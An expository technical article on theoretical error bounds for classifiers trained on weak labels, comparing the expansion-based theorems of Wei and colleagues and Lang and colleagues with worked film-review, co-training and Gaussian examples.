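# Error bounds for students trained on weak labels under neighbourhood expansion: their form, constants and tightness

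## The setting and the quantities in the bounds

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a model trained on labels from a less accurate model, or from a crude rule, becomes more accurate than the source of those labels. The trained model is the student, and the source of the labels is the supervisor, which many papers call the teacher or pseudolabeler. Practitioners depend on this effect wherever correct labels are expensive. They write a few rough rules or prompt a language model, then train a classifier on the resulting labels. In 2023 Burns and colleagues documented the effect in a large study of strong language models that learned from weaker ones. It needs an explanation because a flexible enough student could reproduce every label in its training data, including the mistakes, and would then be exactly as accurate as the supervisor.

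One family of theorems explains it by expansion, a property of which examples are neighbours. Roughly, if wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, and the student treats neighbours alike, then the student cannot copy the mistakes without also getting correctly labelled examples wrong. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, and Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this idea to prove upper bounds on the student's error. Their constants differ, and so do their definitions, which are easy to confuse.

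### A rule that labels film reviews

The running example, from Lang and colleagues, is the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The supervisor is a word rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives it no label. We assume that no review contains both words. The student trains only on the reviews that the rule labelled, using the rule's labels and not the true ones. The rule's labels are called weak labels, whether they are right or wrong.

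Suppose the rule labelled 1,000 truly positive reviews. In 800 of them the critic wrote "incredible", so the weak label is correct. In the other 200 the critic wrote "horrible", perhaps in praise of a villain, so the weak label is wrong. The supervisor error rate, α, is the share of these labels that are wrong, here 20%. Lang and colleagues assume that α is strictly between 0 and 1/2 in every class.

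Two more rates describe the student on the same 1,000 reviews. The disagreement rate, e, is the share on which the student's label differs from the weak label. The student error, m, is the share on which it differs from the true label. Training pushes e down, but the goal is a low m. Only the average of e over all classes can be measured during training, because sorting the reviews by class requires the true labels.

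The same e can go with very different values of m. Suppose the student disagrees with the rule on 150 of the 1,000 reviews, so that e = 15%. If the student corrects 150 of the rule's 200 mistakes and makes none of its own, 50 mistakes remain and m = 5%. If it instead repeats all 200 mistakes and mislabels 150 reviews that the rule had right, m = 35%. If it corrects 120 mistakes and adds 30 of its own, m = 11%. The correction rate, r, is the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student gets right, which in this last case is 120 out of 200, or 60%.

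The worst of these cases illustrates the trivial bound. A student can be wrong about a review only if it disagrees with the weak label or the weak label is itself wrong, so

m ≤ e + α.

This inequality can never show that the student has a lower error than the supervisor, because the bound equals the supervisor's error α when e = 0 and is larger when e is positive. No argument from e and α alone can give a tighter bound, because the student with 150 new mistakes has an error of exactly 35%, which equals the bound. To show an improvement, a bound must also use some other fact about the student or the data.

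Lang and colleagues show with two students why that fact matters. A bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a weight for each word in the text, can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It then fits the weak labels perfectly but learns nothing beyond the rule, so e = 0 and m = α. A simple linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a vector, cannot isolate the two words as well. It therefore does worse on the training objective, but in their experiment on IMDb film reviews it corrected many of the rule's mistakes in one of the two classes.

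### Why the supervisor's mistakes are not random noise

Most work on learning from noisy labels models the errors as random corruption of correct labels. Under class-conditional noise, for instance, all reviews of the same class have the same chance of getting the wrong label, whatever their text. If that chance is below one half for both classes, the correct label is still the more likely one for every review. A learner with enough data can then recover the correct labels by predicting the more likely label, since the errors have no pattern for it to learn.

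The word rule is instead a fixed function of the text, and so is the true label, so the review itself determines whether the rule errs. The chance of a wrong label is 1 on a positive review that contains "horrible" and 0 on a positive review that contains "incredible". The pattern of errors is perfectly learnable, because the best predictor of the weak labels is the rule itself, and more data from the same rule only makes it easier to find. Lang and colleagues conclude that fixed mistakes rule out class-conditional noise and also Tsybakov noise, another standard model, which restricts how often the label is close to a coin flip. They consider even instance-dependent noise, where the chance of an error may vary with the input, arguably the wrong description when that chance is always 0 or 1. The same holds when the supervisor is a weaker language model with a fixed answer for each input.

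### An earlier bound that takes no account of the student

Weak supervision, the practice of training on labels from rules and other rough sources, had error bounds before researchers applied expansion to it. Fu, Chen, Sala and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, estimate the accuracy of each of several labelling sources and combine the sources into a label model, which gives a probability for each possible true label. The student then trains on labels drawn from those probabilities. The key step of their error bound, as Lang and colleagues reproduce it, adds the student's disagreement with the drawn labels to the average distance between the label model's probabilities and the truth.

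We can compute the distance exactly for the word rule. Suppose that positive and negative reviews are equally common, and that the rule labels the same fraction of reviews in each class, with error rate α in both. When the rule labels a review positive, the best label model gives probability 1 − α to positive and α to negative.

- On a correctly labelled review the truth is 1 for the rule's label and 0 for the other. The distance is |1 − (1 − α)| + |0 − α| = 2α.
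- On a wrongly labelled review the truth is the other way round, and the distance is 2(1 − α).
- Correctly labelled reviews make up 1 − α of the labelled ones and wrongly labelled reviews make up α, so the average is (1 − α)·2α + α·2(1 − α) = 4α(1 − α).

At α = 20% this comes to 64%, more than three times the error of the rule. The bound 4α(1 − α) exceeds α whenever α is below 3/4. Since we assume α is below 1/2, the bound never shows an improvement over the rule on labelled examples. On unlabelled reviews the distance is 1, which is worse than the 50% error of random guessing.

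Lang and colleagues state the bound as 4α(1 − α), but this expression is not a valid limit on its own. Their proof drops the disagreement term, which cannot be negative, so the remaining expression is only a minimum value for Fu and colleagues' bound. On each labelled review, the less likely label is drawn with probability α, so any student disagrees with the drawn labels at a rate of at least α. This step is in neither paper. Including the disagreement term therefore raises the minimum to α + 4α(1 − α), or 84% in the example, which is above α for every error rate. The final theorem of Fu and colleagues is looser still, because it replaces the distance with a larger quantity based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

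The problem lies more in the distance term than in a carelessly chosen constant. The term depends on the rule and the true labels but not on the student, so it has the same value for the bag-of-words classifier and the SentenceBERT one. A bound that covers the copying student must allow m = α.

### Neighbourhoods and consistency

The expansion theorems exclude the copying student by requiring that a student label similar examples alike. The neighbourhood of an example is the set of examples that count as similar to it, and the neighbourhood of a set is everything similar to at least one member. Lang and colleagues allow any symmetric definition of similarity. They suggest using all points within a fixed distance in some model's representation or, for text, all fluent paraphrases.

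Wei and colleagues define neighbourhoods in two steps. They first give each example a set of permitted transformations, which contains its augmented copies (altered versions that should keep its class) and every point within a small radius of those copies. Two examples are then neighbours if their transformation sets overlap. For example, with no augmentation and a radius of 0.1, neighbours can be up to 0.2 apart.

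A student is exactly consistent at an example if it gives the same label to the example and to everything close to it. Wei and colleagues count the example's permitted transformations as close, while Lang and colleagues count its neighbours. These definitions differ less than they seem to, because two neighbours in Wei and colleagues' sense share a transformed version. If the student is consistent at both neighbours, it gives each the same label as that shared version, so their labels agree. The inconsistent share, ρ, is the share of examples at which the student is not exactly consistent.

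Exact consistency is a demanding requirement for a neural network, because a single odd paraphrase that flips the label violates it, so Lang and colleagues also allow consistency on average. They fix a tolerance η and count an example as inconsistent only if the student gives a different label to more than a share η of its neighbours. By Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity with a small average is rarely large), ρ is then at most the average rate of label changes divided by η. If the student changes its label on 1% of all pairs of a review and a random neighbour, and η is 10%, then ρ is at most 1%/10% = 10%. The theorem can therefore apply even if every review has some paraphrase that changes the student's label. However, it requires a stricter form of expansion, which must still hold after a small share of the links between neighbours is removed.

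Even the true labelling may fail the exact test, since a transformation such as deleting "not" from "not worth seeing" can turn a negative review into a positive one. Wei and colleagues use μ, the class overlap, for the share of examples whose true class changes under at least one permitted transformation, and they expect it to be small or negligible.

### Two ways to measure expansion

Wei and colleagues measure expansion within a class. Their factor (written C here, although both papers write c) is the minimum ratio of the size of a small set's neighbourhood to the size of the set, with both sizes taken as shares of the class. The condition covers only sets up to a chosen size, and the required neighbourhood size is capped at the whole class. Suppose C = 3 in the class of 1,000 positive reviews. Any 50 of them, 5% of the class, must then have a neighbourhood of at least 150 reviews, or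 15%. An example counts as its own neighbour, so at least 100 reviews in the neighbourhood lie outside the original set. For the same reason, every set satisfies the condition when C = 1.

Lang and colleagues measure expansion from one set to another. For the correction of wrong labels, they measure it from the correctly labelled examples of a class to the wrongly labelled ones. Each subset of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours in some share of the wrongly labelled ones. Their factor c is the smallest ratio of that share to the subset's share of the correctly labelled examples. If c = 0.8, any 400 of the 800 correctly labelled reviews (50%) must together neighbour at least 0.8 × 50% = 40% of the 200 wrongly labelled reviews, which is 80 reviews. All 800 together can neighbour at most all 200, a ratio of 1, so c cannot exceed 1 in this use.

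| | Within-class factor C | Relative factor c |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Wei and colleagues | Lang and colleagues |
| Sets that must expand | Small ones, up to a maximum size | Large ones, above a cutoff q |
| What the neighbourhood is a share of | The whole class | The wrongly labelled examples |
| Useful range | Above 1 | Above 0, at most 1 |

A value of C = 3 and a value of c = 0.8 are therefore not on one scale, and no formula converts one into the other. Two invented arrangements of the 1,000 reviews make the point. In one, the reviews form 200 groups of five, each with four correct labels and one wrong label, and reviews are neighbours only inside their group. Any correctly labelled reviews spread over k groups make up at most k/200 of their kind and reach exactly k/200 of the wrongly labelled ones, so c = 1, the best possible value. Yet a whole group has no neighbours outside itself,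 so C = 1, which is no expansion at all. (Wei and colleagues mention a weaker version of their condition that covers only subsets of the wrongly labelled examples. By that measure the factor here is 5.)

Now let all 800 correctly labelled reviews be neighbours of one another, and let the 200 wrongly labelled ones be neighbours of one another and of 400 of the correctly labelled ones. Among sets of up to 200 reviews, the set of all the wrongly labelled reviews grows least, from 200 to 600, so C = 3. But the other 400 correctly labelled reviews have no wrongly labelled neighbours, so c = 0 if q is below one half and every subset has to expand.

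Lang and colleagues require expansion only of sets that some available student produces, each consisting of the correctly labelled examples on which that student is both right and consistent. The value of c thus depends on the student class as well as on the data. The published version of their paper adds a proposition that the condition fails if the class contains an exact copy of the supervisor. The copy is right on every correctly labelled example but inconsistent at each one that has a wrongly labelled neighbour. The remaining examples have no wrongly labelled neighbours, so the set they form does not expand. This argument needs the remaining examples to exceed the cutoff q. If they do not, the copy is inconsistent on so many examples that it fails the theorem's separate requirement on the student. In both cases, the theorem gives no guarantee for the bag-of-words classifier.

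### A property of the population, not of the training sample

Both papers assume expansion of the population, meaning the full distribution from which the examples come, and not of the training set. Wei and colleagues give an example in which the population expands but a training set of any realistic size does not expand at all. Each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions with variance 1/d in every direction, and the permitted transformations of a point are all points within 1/(2√d) of it. The population then expands by a factor of 1.5 for sets of up to half a class. In 10,000 dimensions, however, neighbours have to lie within 0.01 of each other, and two random draws from one class are typically about 1.4 apart, so no training example has a neighbour other than itself. The expansion factor also depends heavily on the choice of neighbourhood. With three times the radius, the same cloud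 expands by a factor of 6 for sets of up to 16% of a class.

The rates α, e and m in the theorems are also population rates. Both papers can use ordinary generalization bounds to relate the disagreement on a finite sample to e. Lang and colleagues treat this step as separate and almost unrelated.

Expansion itself is harder to estimate, because a sample of correctly labelled reviews and a sample of wrongly labelled ones may not contain a single neighbouring pair, even where the population expands well. Any check therefore has to get neighbours from outside the sample. Lang and colleagues generate paraphrases. Wei and colleagues used pictures from BigGAN, an image generator, so that they could search everything it can produce. They found correctly classified neighbours of misclassified images this way, while the nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away.

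## How expansion forces a student to disagree with wrong labels

The trivial bound m ≤ e + α is loose because it counts every disagreement with a weak label as a mistake by the student, although some disagreements are corrections. If the data expand, a consistent student must correct a minimum number of wrong labels, and a simple count then gives a bound on its error from that minimum.

### What a correction is worth

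Consider one class in a task with two labels. A student can disagree with a weak label in two ways. It can correct an example that the supervisor had wrong, or it can make a new mistake on an example that the supervisor had right. Corrections make up a share αr of the class, so new mistakes make up e − αr. The student's errors are these new mistakes plus the supervisor's mistakes that it repeats, which make up α − αr. Therefore

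m = (e − αr) + (α − αr) = e + α − 2αr.

Suppose the word rule mislabels 20 of 100 positive reviews. The student disagrees with the rule on 18 of the 100, and the rule is wrong on 16 of those 18.

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rule right (80 reviews) | 78 | 2 |
| Rule wrong (20 reviews) | 16 | 4 |

The correction rate is r = 16/20 = 0.8, and the student's error is 18% + 20% − 2 × 16% = 6%. The factor of 2 appears because the trivial bound counts each corrected review twice, once as a disagreement and once as a mistake by the rule, even though the student labels it correctly.

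With e and α fixed, each additional correction lowers m by two points because the student makes one fewer new mistake and one fewer repeated mistake. The student is more accurate than the rule exactly when more than half of its disagreements with the rule are corrections.

With three or more labels, there is another way to disagree. If reviews can also be neutral, the rule may call a positive review negative while the student calls it neutral. This disagreement corrects nothing, and it is not a new mistake either, because the rule already had the review wrong. New mistakes then make up less than e − αr, and the equation becomes an inequality:

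m ≤ e + α − 2αr.

Lang and colleagues split the disagreements the same way in their proof, though they do not write out this formula. We can measure e during training, and the theorems take α as given, so r is the only unknown on the right-hand side. Proving an upper bound on the student's error therefore means proving a lower bound on its correction rate.

### From correct labels to wrong ones

Lang and colleagues obtain such a lower bound by starting from the reviews that the rule labelled correctly. For example, a positive review praises "an incredible, terrifying villain", and a paraphrase of it praises "a horrible, terrifying villain". The rule labels the first positive and the second negative. If a student calls the first review positive and gives its paraphrases the same label, it must also call the second positive, which corrects the rule's error. The general argument has four steps.

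1. Among the correctly labelled examples of a class, take those on which the student is both right and consistent. Let v be their share of the correctly labelled examples.
2. If v is above the cutoff q, relative expansion applies to this set, so its members have neighbours among at least a share cv of the wrongly labelled examples.
3. Since the student is consistent at every member of the set, it gives each of these neighbours the same label as the member.
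4. That label is correct for the member. It is also correct for the neighbour, because both belong to the same class. The student is therefore right where the supervisor is wrong.

Therefore r ≥ cv. The argument requires the student to be consistent only at the correctly labelled end of each link, so the student may be inconsistent at the wrongly labelled examples.

If the student is consistent only on average, the third step fails for some neighbours. Lang and colleagues then count only the neighbours that get the same label. Links to these neighbours carry at least a fraction 1 − η of the total link weight, where a link's weight is the product of the probabilities of the two examples it joins. The stricter form of expansion guarantees that any set of neighbours with at least that fraction of the weight is still large.

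We can't observe v because it depends on the true labels, but we can get around this by applying the argument repeatedly. Suppose that c = 0.8, the student is exactly consistent everywhere, and all we know about the 100 reviews is that the rule mislabelled 20 of them and the student disagrees with the rule on 18.

- At worst, all 18 disagreements are new mistakes. The student is then right on at least 62 of the 80 correctly labelled reviews, or 77.5%. These have neighbours among at least 0.8 × 77.5% = 62% of the 20 wrongly labelled reviews. That is 12.4 reviews, so the student makes at least 13 corrections.
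- With 13 corrections among the 18 disagreements, at most 5 are new mistakes. The student is right on at least 75 of the 80, and the same calculation gives at least 15 corrections.
- This leaves at most 3 new mistakes, and the next round gives at least 16 corrections.
- This leaves at most 2 new mistakes, and a further round again gives 16.

Since r is at least 80% and m is at most 6%, the student in the table is the worst one the argument allows. For shares of a large population, we cannot round up to whole reviews, so the process settles at r = 77.5% and m = 7%. Lang and colleagues' full theorem solves for this end point algebraically and adds a term for inconsistent examples.

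The same reasoning limits how closely a consistent student can fit the weak labels. Suppose it is right on every correctly labelled review, so that v = 1. It must still correct at least a share c of the rule's mistakes, which means that

e ≥ cα,

or 16% in the example. The student cannot get below this minimum by making new mistakes in order to avoid corrections. If it gets 1% of the correctly labelled reviews wrong, its disagreement rises by 0.8 points, while the corrections that expansion requires fall by only 0.16 points. (This limit on e is our own consequence of r ≥ cv. It applies as long as v stays above the cutoff.) Some disagreement with the weak labels is thus unavoidable for a consistent student, and in the best case all of it consists of corrections.

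### From shared mistakes to new ones

Wei and colleagues use the same links in the other direction, starting from the examples that both the supervisor and the student get wrong. A consistent student gives the neighbours of these examples the same wrong labels. If the supervisor labelled a neighbour correctly, the student has made a new mistake, which counts towards e. A student that repeats many of the supervisor's mistakes must therefore also disagree with many correct labels.

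To count these new mistakes, let s be the share of the class that consists of shared mistakes, so that s = α(1 − r). By within-class expansion, their neighbourhood makes up at least a share Cs of the class. At most α of that can be wrongly labelled, so at least Cs − α consists of correctly labelled examples on which the student is now wrong. The student also disagrees with the supervisor on every mistake that it does correct, and these make up α − s. The two groups do not overlap, so

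e ≥ (Cs − α) + (α − s) = (C − 1)s.

The shared mistakes therefore make up at most e/(C − 1) of the class. With C = 5 and 18 disagreements, there are at most 18/4 = 4.5 shared mistakes, so at most 4. The student corrects at least 16 of the rule's 20 mistakes, and m is again at most 6%. We chose C = 5 to give this answer, so the match does not imply that a within-class factor of 5 is equivalent to a relative factor of 0.8.

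Wei and colleagues prove the simplest case by contradiction, for an exactly consistent student with e = α. If the shared mistakes made up more than α/(C − 1), they would have more correctly labelled neighbours than there are shared mistakes. The student's new mistakes would then outnumber the mistakes it repeats, and its total disagreement would exceed α. The direct count above gives the same limit without assuming that e = α. Their full theorem uses this limit to bound the student's error by a constant multiple of the supervisor's.

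The two directions of relative expansion are equivalent at its strongest level, c = 1. Suppose that c = 1 holds from correctly to wrongly labelled reviews, for every subset and with no cutoff, and take any 30% of the wrongly labelled reviews. The correctly labelled reviews with no neighbour in this set can have neighbours only among the other 70% of the wrongly labelled ones. Since c = 1, these correctly labelled reviews make up at most 70% of all correctly labelled reviews, so at least 30% do have a neighbour in the set. Expansion by a factor of 1 in one direction therefore implies it in the other.

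When c is below 1, the data may support only one of the arguments. In the second invented arrangement of 1,000 reviews, c = 0 if the cutoff is below one half, so the first argument gives no bound, but because C = 3, the second still limits the shared mistakes to e/2. In the positive class of their film reviews, Lang and colleagues measured enough expansion for the first argument but not for the second.

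### Two independent views

In one special case, the correction rate is known exactly and the inequality becomes a formula. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) studies examples with two separate descriptions, or views. If the example is a web page, one view can be the text of the page and the other the text of the links pointing to it. The paper assumes that either view is enough to determine the true label. A crude supervisor might label a page a faculty member's home page whenever a link to it contains the words "my advisor". The student learns from the supervisor's labels but sees only the text of the page.

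Their main assumption is that the two views are independent given the true label. Among faculty pages, then, the words in the links carry no information about the words on the page. The supervisor's mistakes depend only on the links, so to the student they look like random noise, spread evenly over all kinds of pages in the class. This class-conditional noise cannot describe the word rule for film reviews, because there the student reads the same words that cause the rule's mistakes. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) uses the same reduction to random noise but does not require each view to determine the true label.

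Independence also fixes the correction rate. The student is no more likely to be wrong where the supervisor erred than where it did not, so its error rate on the supervisor's mistakes is simply m, and r = 1 − m. If we put this into the accounting rule for two classes, we get

m = e + α − 2α(1 − m),

(1 − 2α)m = e − α,

m = (e − α)/(1 − 2α).

Suppose the supervisor mislabels 20 of 100 faculty pages and the student has an error of 5%. The student corrects 19 of the supervisor's mistakes, repeats one, and makes new mistakes on 4 of the other 80 pages. It therefore disagrees with the supervisor on 23 pages, and the formula gives its error as (23% − 20%)/0.6 = 5%. With more than two classes, the same substitution gives an upper bound instead of an equality.

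This form of the result is Lang and colleagues' rephrasing. Blum and Mitchell proved a similar linear relation between a student's observed and true errors, but with a measure of error that balances the two classes. They avoided the plain disagreement rate because it can favour a worse student. Suppose the supervisor mislabels two thirds of the positive pages and none of the negative ones. A student that calls every page negative then disagrees with the weak labels half as often as a perfect student does. The balanced measure avoids this problem as long as the supervisor's error rates on the two classes add up to less than 1, even if one of them is above one half.

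If the student's errors are independent of the supervisor's, e cannot be below α. A perfect student disagrees with the supervisor on exactly the supervisor's mistakes, so e = α, and each error the student makes raises e on average. The film-review student has e = 18% and α = 20%, so it does not fit the formula, which would give an error of about −3%. It repeats 4 of the rule's 20 mistakes (20%) but is wrong on only 2 of the other 80 reviews (2.5%). Its errors are concentrated where the rule also errs, as we would expect when both read the same text.

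### Why the formula breaks down near one half

The factor 1/(1 − 2α) grows without limit as α approaches one half. Suppose, for example, that the student gets 100 more examples of a class wrong, chosen independently of the supervisor's mistakes. With α = 20%, the weak label was right on 80 of them, so the student now disagrees with it there. On the other 20 the weak label was wrong, and the student now agrees with it. The number of disagreements rises by only 60, so we divide this change by 0.6 to recover the number of added errors.

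With α = 45%, the same 100 errors add only 10 disagreements (55 new ones minus 45 that disappear). At α = 50% they add none, so a perfect student and one that is always wrong both disagree with half of the weak labels, and e contains no information about m. Above 50%, errors remove more disagreements than they add, so a student that makes more errors agrees with the weak labels more often. This is why the student that called every page negative looked better than a perfect one.

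As α approaches 50%, any inaccuracy in the inputs has a larger effect on the estimate of m. At α = 45%, an error of one percentage point in measuring e changes the estimate by ten points, compared with 1.7 points at α = 20%. Measuring e ten times as precisely takes about a hundred times as many examples. The student's error itself does not become infinite, because for a student of fixed quality e − α shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2α, and the ratio (e − α)/(1 − 2α) stays the same. Blum and Mitchell's result has a similar dependence. The running time of their method is polynomial in 1/(1 − α − β), where α and β are the error rates in the two classes, and this factor becomes 1/(1 − 2α) when the two rates are equal.

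### From independence to expansion

Lang and colleagues show that the two-view case is an instance of the first neighbour argument. They treat two examples as neighbours when the student's view of both is identical, so the student always gives neighbours the same label. By independence, any set of page texts is equally common among the correctly and the wrongly labelled pages of a class, which gives c = 1 with no cutoff. The inequality r ≥ cv becomes r ≥ v, which holds with equality because both sides are 1 − m.

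Independence is a strong assumption, and Blum and Mitchell doubted that it was plausible for web pages. They pointed out that under independence only four labellings fit the unlabelled data: the true one, its reverse, and the two that give every page the same label. A supervisor only slightly better than chance is then enough to pick out the true one, but real data rarely narrow the choice this far.

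Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced independence with a much weaker expansion condition, which requires enough positive examples on which one view's classifier is confident and the other's is not. Under independence, even a tiny set of examples in one view expands to nearly all of the other. Their proof requires classifiers that are never wrong when confident, and they treat the spread of wrong labels only heuristically, whereas both neighbour arguments above allow for a supervisor that makes mistakes.

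## The self-training bound, proportional to the supervisor's error

A limit on the mistakes that a student shares with its supervisor can be turned into a bound on the student's whole error. Wei and colleagues do this in their Theorem 4.3, which gives

m ≤ 2α/(C − 1) + 2Cμ/(C − 1).

Here α and m are shares of all examples, averaged over the classes, C is the within-class expansion factor and μ is the class overlap. If the classes do not overlap, the student's error is at most a fixed multiple of the supervisor's. With C = 5 that multiple is 2/4, so if the supervisor's error is 20%, the student's is at most 10%. An overlap of 1% adds 2.5 percentage points to this bound.

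The theorem covers a student that minimises a weighted sum of the disagreement rate e and the inconsistent share ρ. We will call this training objective J:

J = (C + 1)/(C − 1) · e + 2C/(C − 1) · ρ − α.

With C = 5, for instance, J = 1.5e + 2.5ρ − α. The −α term is there so that J is itself an upper bound on the student's error. It doesn't affect which student has the lowest J, because α is the same for all of them.

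### The conditions

Let ā be the supervisor's error rate in the class where it does worst. The theorem requires ā to be below 1/3. It also requires an expansion factor above 3 in every class, for all sets that make up at most a fraction ā of the class. C is the smaller of this expansion factor and 1/ā.

C is capped at 1/ā because a neighbourhood cannot be larger than the class. Suppose the word rule mislabels 20% of the positive reviews, and small sets of reviews have neighbourhoods ten times their size. The neighbourhood of all the mislabelled reviews together can be at most five times their number, because that is the whole class. The proof requires a single factor that holds for every set of mislabelled reviews, so C is 5 rather than 10.

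The proof works for any C above 1 and does not require C to be above 3. But the multiple 2/(C − 1) is below 1 only if C is above 3, which the cap allows only if ā is below 1/3. Otherwise the bound still holds but is no better than the supervisor's own error.

The theorem also assumes that the supervisor labels every example. Lang and colleagues adapt it to rules that leave some examples unlabelled by counting each of those as a mistake, but the condition on ā then requires the rule to label more than two thirds of every class. Their word rule labels about 6% of the IMDb reviews, so we can apply the theorem only to the labelled reviews, treated as a population of their own.

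### From the training objective to the theorem

To prove the bound, Wei and colleagues first show that m ≤ J for every student, whether or not it minimises J (Lemma 4.2). They then compare the minimiser of J with the true labelling, treated as if it were a student.

We can work out J for the true labelling directly. It disagrees with the weak labels exactly where the supervisor is wrong, so e = α. It is inconsistent only where classes overlap, so ρ is at most μ. Therefore its J is at most

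(C + 1)/(C − 1) · α + 2C/(C − 1) · μ − α = 2α/(C − 1) + 2Cμ/(C − 1).

The minimiser's J cannot be higher than this, and its error cannot be higher than its J, which proves the theorem.

The student only has to match the true labelling's value of J, which may be above the minimum. Each point by which it exceeds that value raises the bound by one point. The student model still has to be flexible enough to come close to the true labelling, or to something else with an equally low J. Lemma 4.2 is also the part that Wei and colleagues carry over to finite training sets, because it holds for any network that training produces.

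The lemma also explains why copying the supervisor is a poor solution when C is above 3. A copy has m = α, so its J is at least α, while the J of the true labelling is 2α/(C − 1) if there is no overlap, which is less than α for such C. With C = 5 and α = 20%, the lemma implies that the copy is inconsistent on at least 16% of the examples, since otherwise 2.5ρ − 20% would be less than the copy's error of 20%.

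For C below 3 the copy can win. Take 100 positive reviews, of which the rule mislabels 20. Let 12 of these 20 be neighbours of every review in the class, and let the other 8 be neighbours only of the 20. All the correctly labelled reviews are neighbours of one another. The set that grows least is the group of 8, which grows to 20, so C = 2.5. A copy of the rule can be consistent everywhere except at the 12 reviews with links to both sides, so e = 0 and ρ = 12%. With the weights for C = 2.5, its J comes to 20%. The true labelling has a J of about 27%, so minimising J would favour the copy. (We made up this arrangement. Wei and colleagues say only that the stricter requirement allows for the worst effect that wrong labels could have on the student.)

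### Where the weights come from

Lemma 4.2 follows from a more general result, Theorem A.2, which gives

m ≤ 2(q + ρ) + e − α.

Here q is a size cutoff. Every set of wrongly labelled examples larger than q must have more correctly labelled neighbours than members, by some margin. If the student's disagreements and inconsistencies together exceed α by no more than that margin, then the set of examples where the student is consistent and shares the supervisor's mistake has size at most q.

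The accounting rule for corrections gives a quick way to see where both 2s come from, although Wei and colleagues take a longer route. We had m ≤ e + α − 2αr. If s is the share of examples that the supervisor and the student both get wrong, then αr = α − s, and the rule becomes

m ≤ e − α + 2s.

For a fixed e, each shared mistake thus adds two errors, just as each correction removes two. The shared mistakes at which the student is consistent make up at most q, and the rest make up at most ρ, so s ≤ q + ρ. Substituting this bound gives Theorem A.2.

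In their own proof, Wei and colleagues derive the 2 in front of ρ differently. They count every inconsistent example as an error, then allow for these examples again when they bound the number of new mistakes.

To get from Theorem A.2 to Lemma 4.2, we need a value for q, which we can derive from the expansion factor. We already found that for an exactly consistent student, shared mistakes make up at most e/(C − 1) of a class. Now let v be the share of the class made up of shared mistakes at which the student is consistent. We can bound v by the same count, except that some of the examples previously counted as disagreements may instead be examples at which the student is inconsistent. We therefore replace e with e + ρ, so v is at most (e + ρ)/(C − 1).

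The cap on C matters here, because the count assumes that the neighbourhood of these mistakes makes up at least Cv of the class, which is impossible if Cv exceeds 1. With q = (e + ρ)/(C − 1), Theorem A.2 becomes

m ≤ 2(e + ρ)/(C − 1) + 2ρ + e − α,

and collecting terms gives J. The weight on e is thus 1 + 2/(C − 1) and the weight on ρ is 2 + 2/(C − 1). When we evaluate J at the true labelling, the 1 cancels against −α and leaves 2α/(C − 1). The 2 in the final theorem is therefore the price of a shared mistake in the accounting rule.

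The argument works inside one class at a time. Since C is the same for all classes and J is a weighted sum, averaging over the classes gives the lemma for the whole population.

### How the bound changes with the supervisor's error

For a fixed C, the bound is linear in the supervisor's error α. If C = 6 and there is no overlap, the student's error is at most 0.4α.

However, C cannot stay fixed as α grows, because it may not exceed 1/ā. The best possible case is that all classes have the same error rate, the classes do not overlap, and expansion is strong enough to reach the cap. Then C = 1/α, and the bound is

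2α/(1/α − 1) = 2α²/(1 − α).

The best-case bound is 2.2% when the supervisor's error is 10%, 10% when it is 20%, and 25.7% when it is 30%. The bound equals the supervisor's error α when α is one third. A more accurate supervisor lowers the bound both because there are fewer mistakes to correct and because C can be larger. For small α, halving the supervisor's error therefore cuts the best-case bound to about a quarter.

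For the same average error, the best-case bound is higher when error rates differ between classes, because the class with the highest error rate limits C for all of them. If two equally common classes have error rates of 10% and 30%, the average is still 20%, but C is at most 3.3 and the best-case bound is 17.1%, compared with 10% when both classes have 20% error.

The cap on C is also lower for a class that falls into separate parts. A Stanford AI Lab blog post describes this as a limitation of the theory, because one large class may be a union of smaller subclasses with few links between them. If a class consists of two equal halves with no links between them, a set inside one half can grow to at most half the class, so C is at most 1/(2ā). At an error rate of 10%, C is then at most 5 and the bound is at least 5%, compared with at least 2.2% for a connected class.

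Practitioners can raise C by using stronger augmentation, which gives each example more neighbours. The same post suggests this is one reason methods such as FixMatch and Noisy Student, which alter images heavily during training, work so well. It also notes that too much augmentation makes neighbours of examples from different classes, which increases μ.

### The Gaussian example

We can calculate C for Wei and colleagues' Gaussian clouds. The expansion factor of 1.5 at their basic radius is too small for Theorem 4.3, but the factor of 6 at three times that radius is large enough. The larger factor holds for sets of up to 16% of a class, so the theorem applies to any supervisor with ā of at most 16%, and the multiple of the supervisor's error is 2/5 = 0.4.

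The formula behind these round figures allows a finer calculation. Among all sets that hold a given share of a Gaussian distribution, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) grows least when expanded to its neighbourhood. At the basic radius, this expansion moves the boundary out by one standard deviation, so a set with share p has a neighbourhood with share at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 1), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Tripling the radius changes the 1 to a 3.

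For sets containing 10% of the class, this gives a neighbourhood of 38.9% at the basic radius, an expansion factor of 3.9. The basic radius is therefore sufficient for supervisor errors up to about 17%. The table gives the resulting bounds, which we calculated assuming equal class errors and no overlap.

| Supervisor's error | Bound at the basic radius | Bound at three times the radius | Best case for any data |
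|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 22% (no improvement) | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 47% (no improvement) | 26.0% | 25.7% |

At three times the radius, the bounds are already close to the best case, so even larger neighbourhoods would hardly lower them. Larger neighbourhoods would also require the classes to be further apart.

### Choosing the weights without knowing C

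The weights in J depend on C, which nobody knows in practice. Lang and colleagues object that training a student that the theorem covers therefore requires knowing the expansion in advance. In its informal version of the theorem, the Stanford AI Lab says only that a suitable weight on consistency exists.

The problem turns out to be smaller than it looks. Only the ratio of the two weights affects which student is the minimiser, so we can divide J by the weight on e and drop the constant. The student then minimises

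e + λρ, with λ = 2C/(C + 1).

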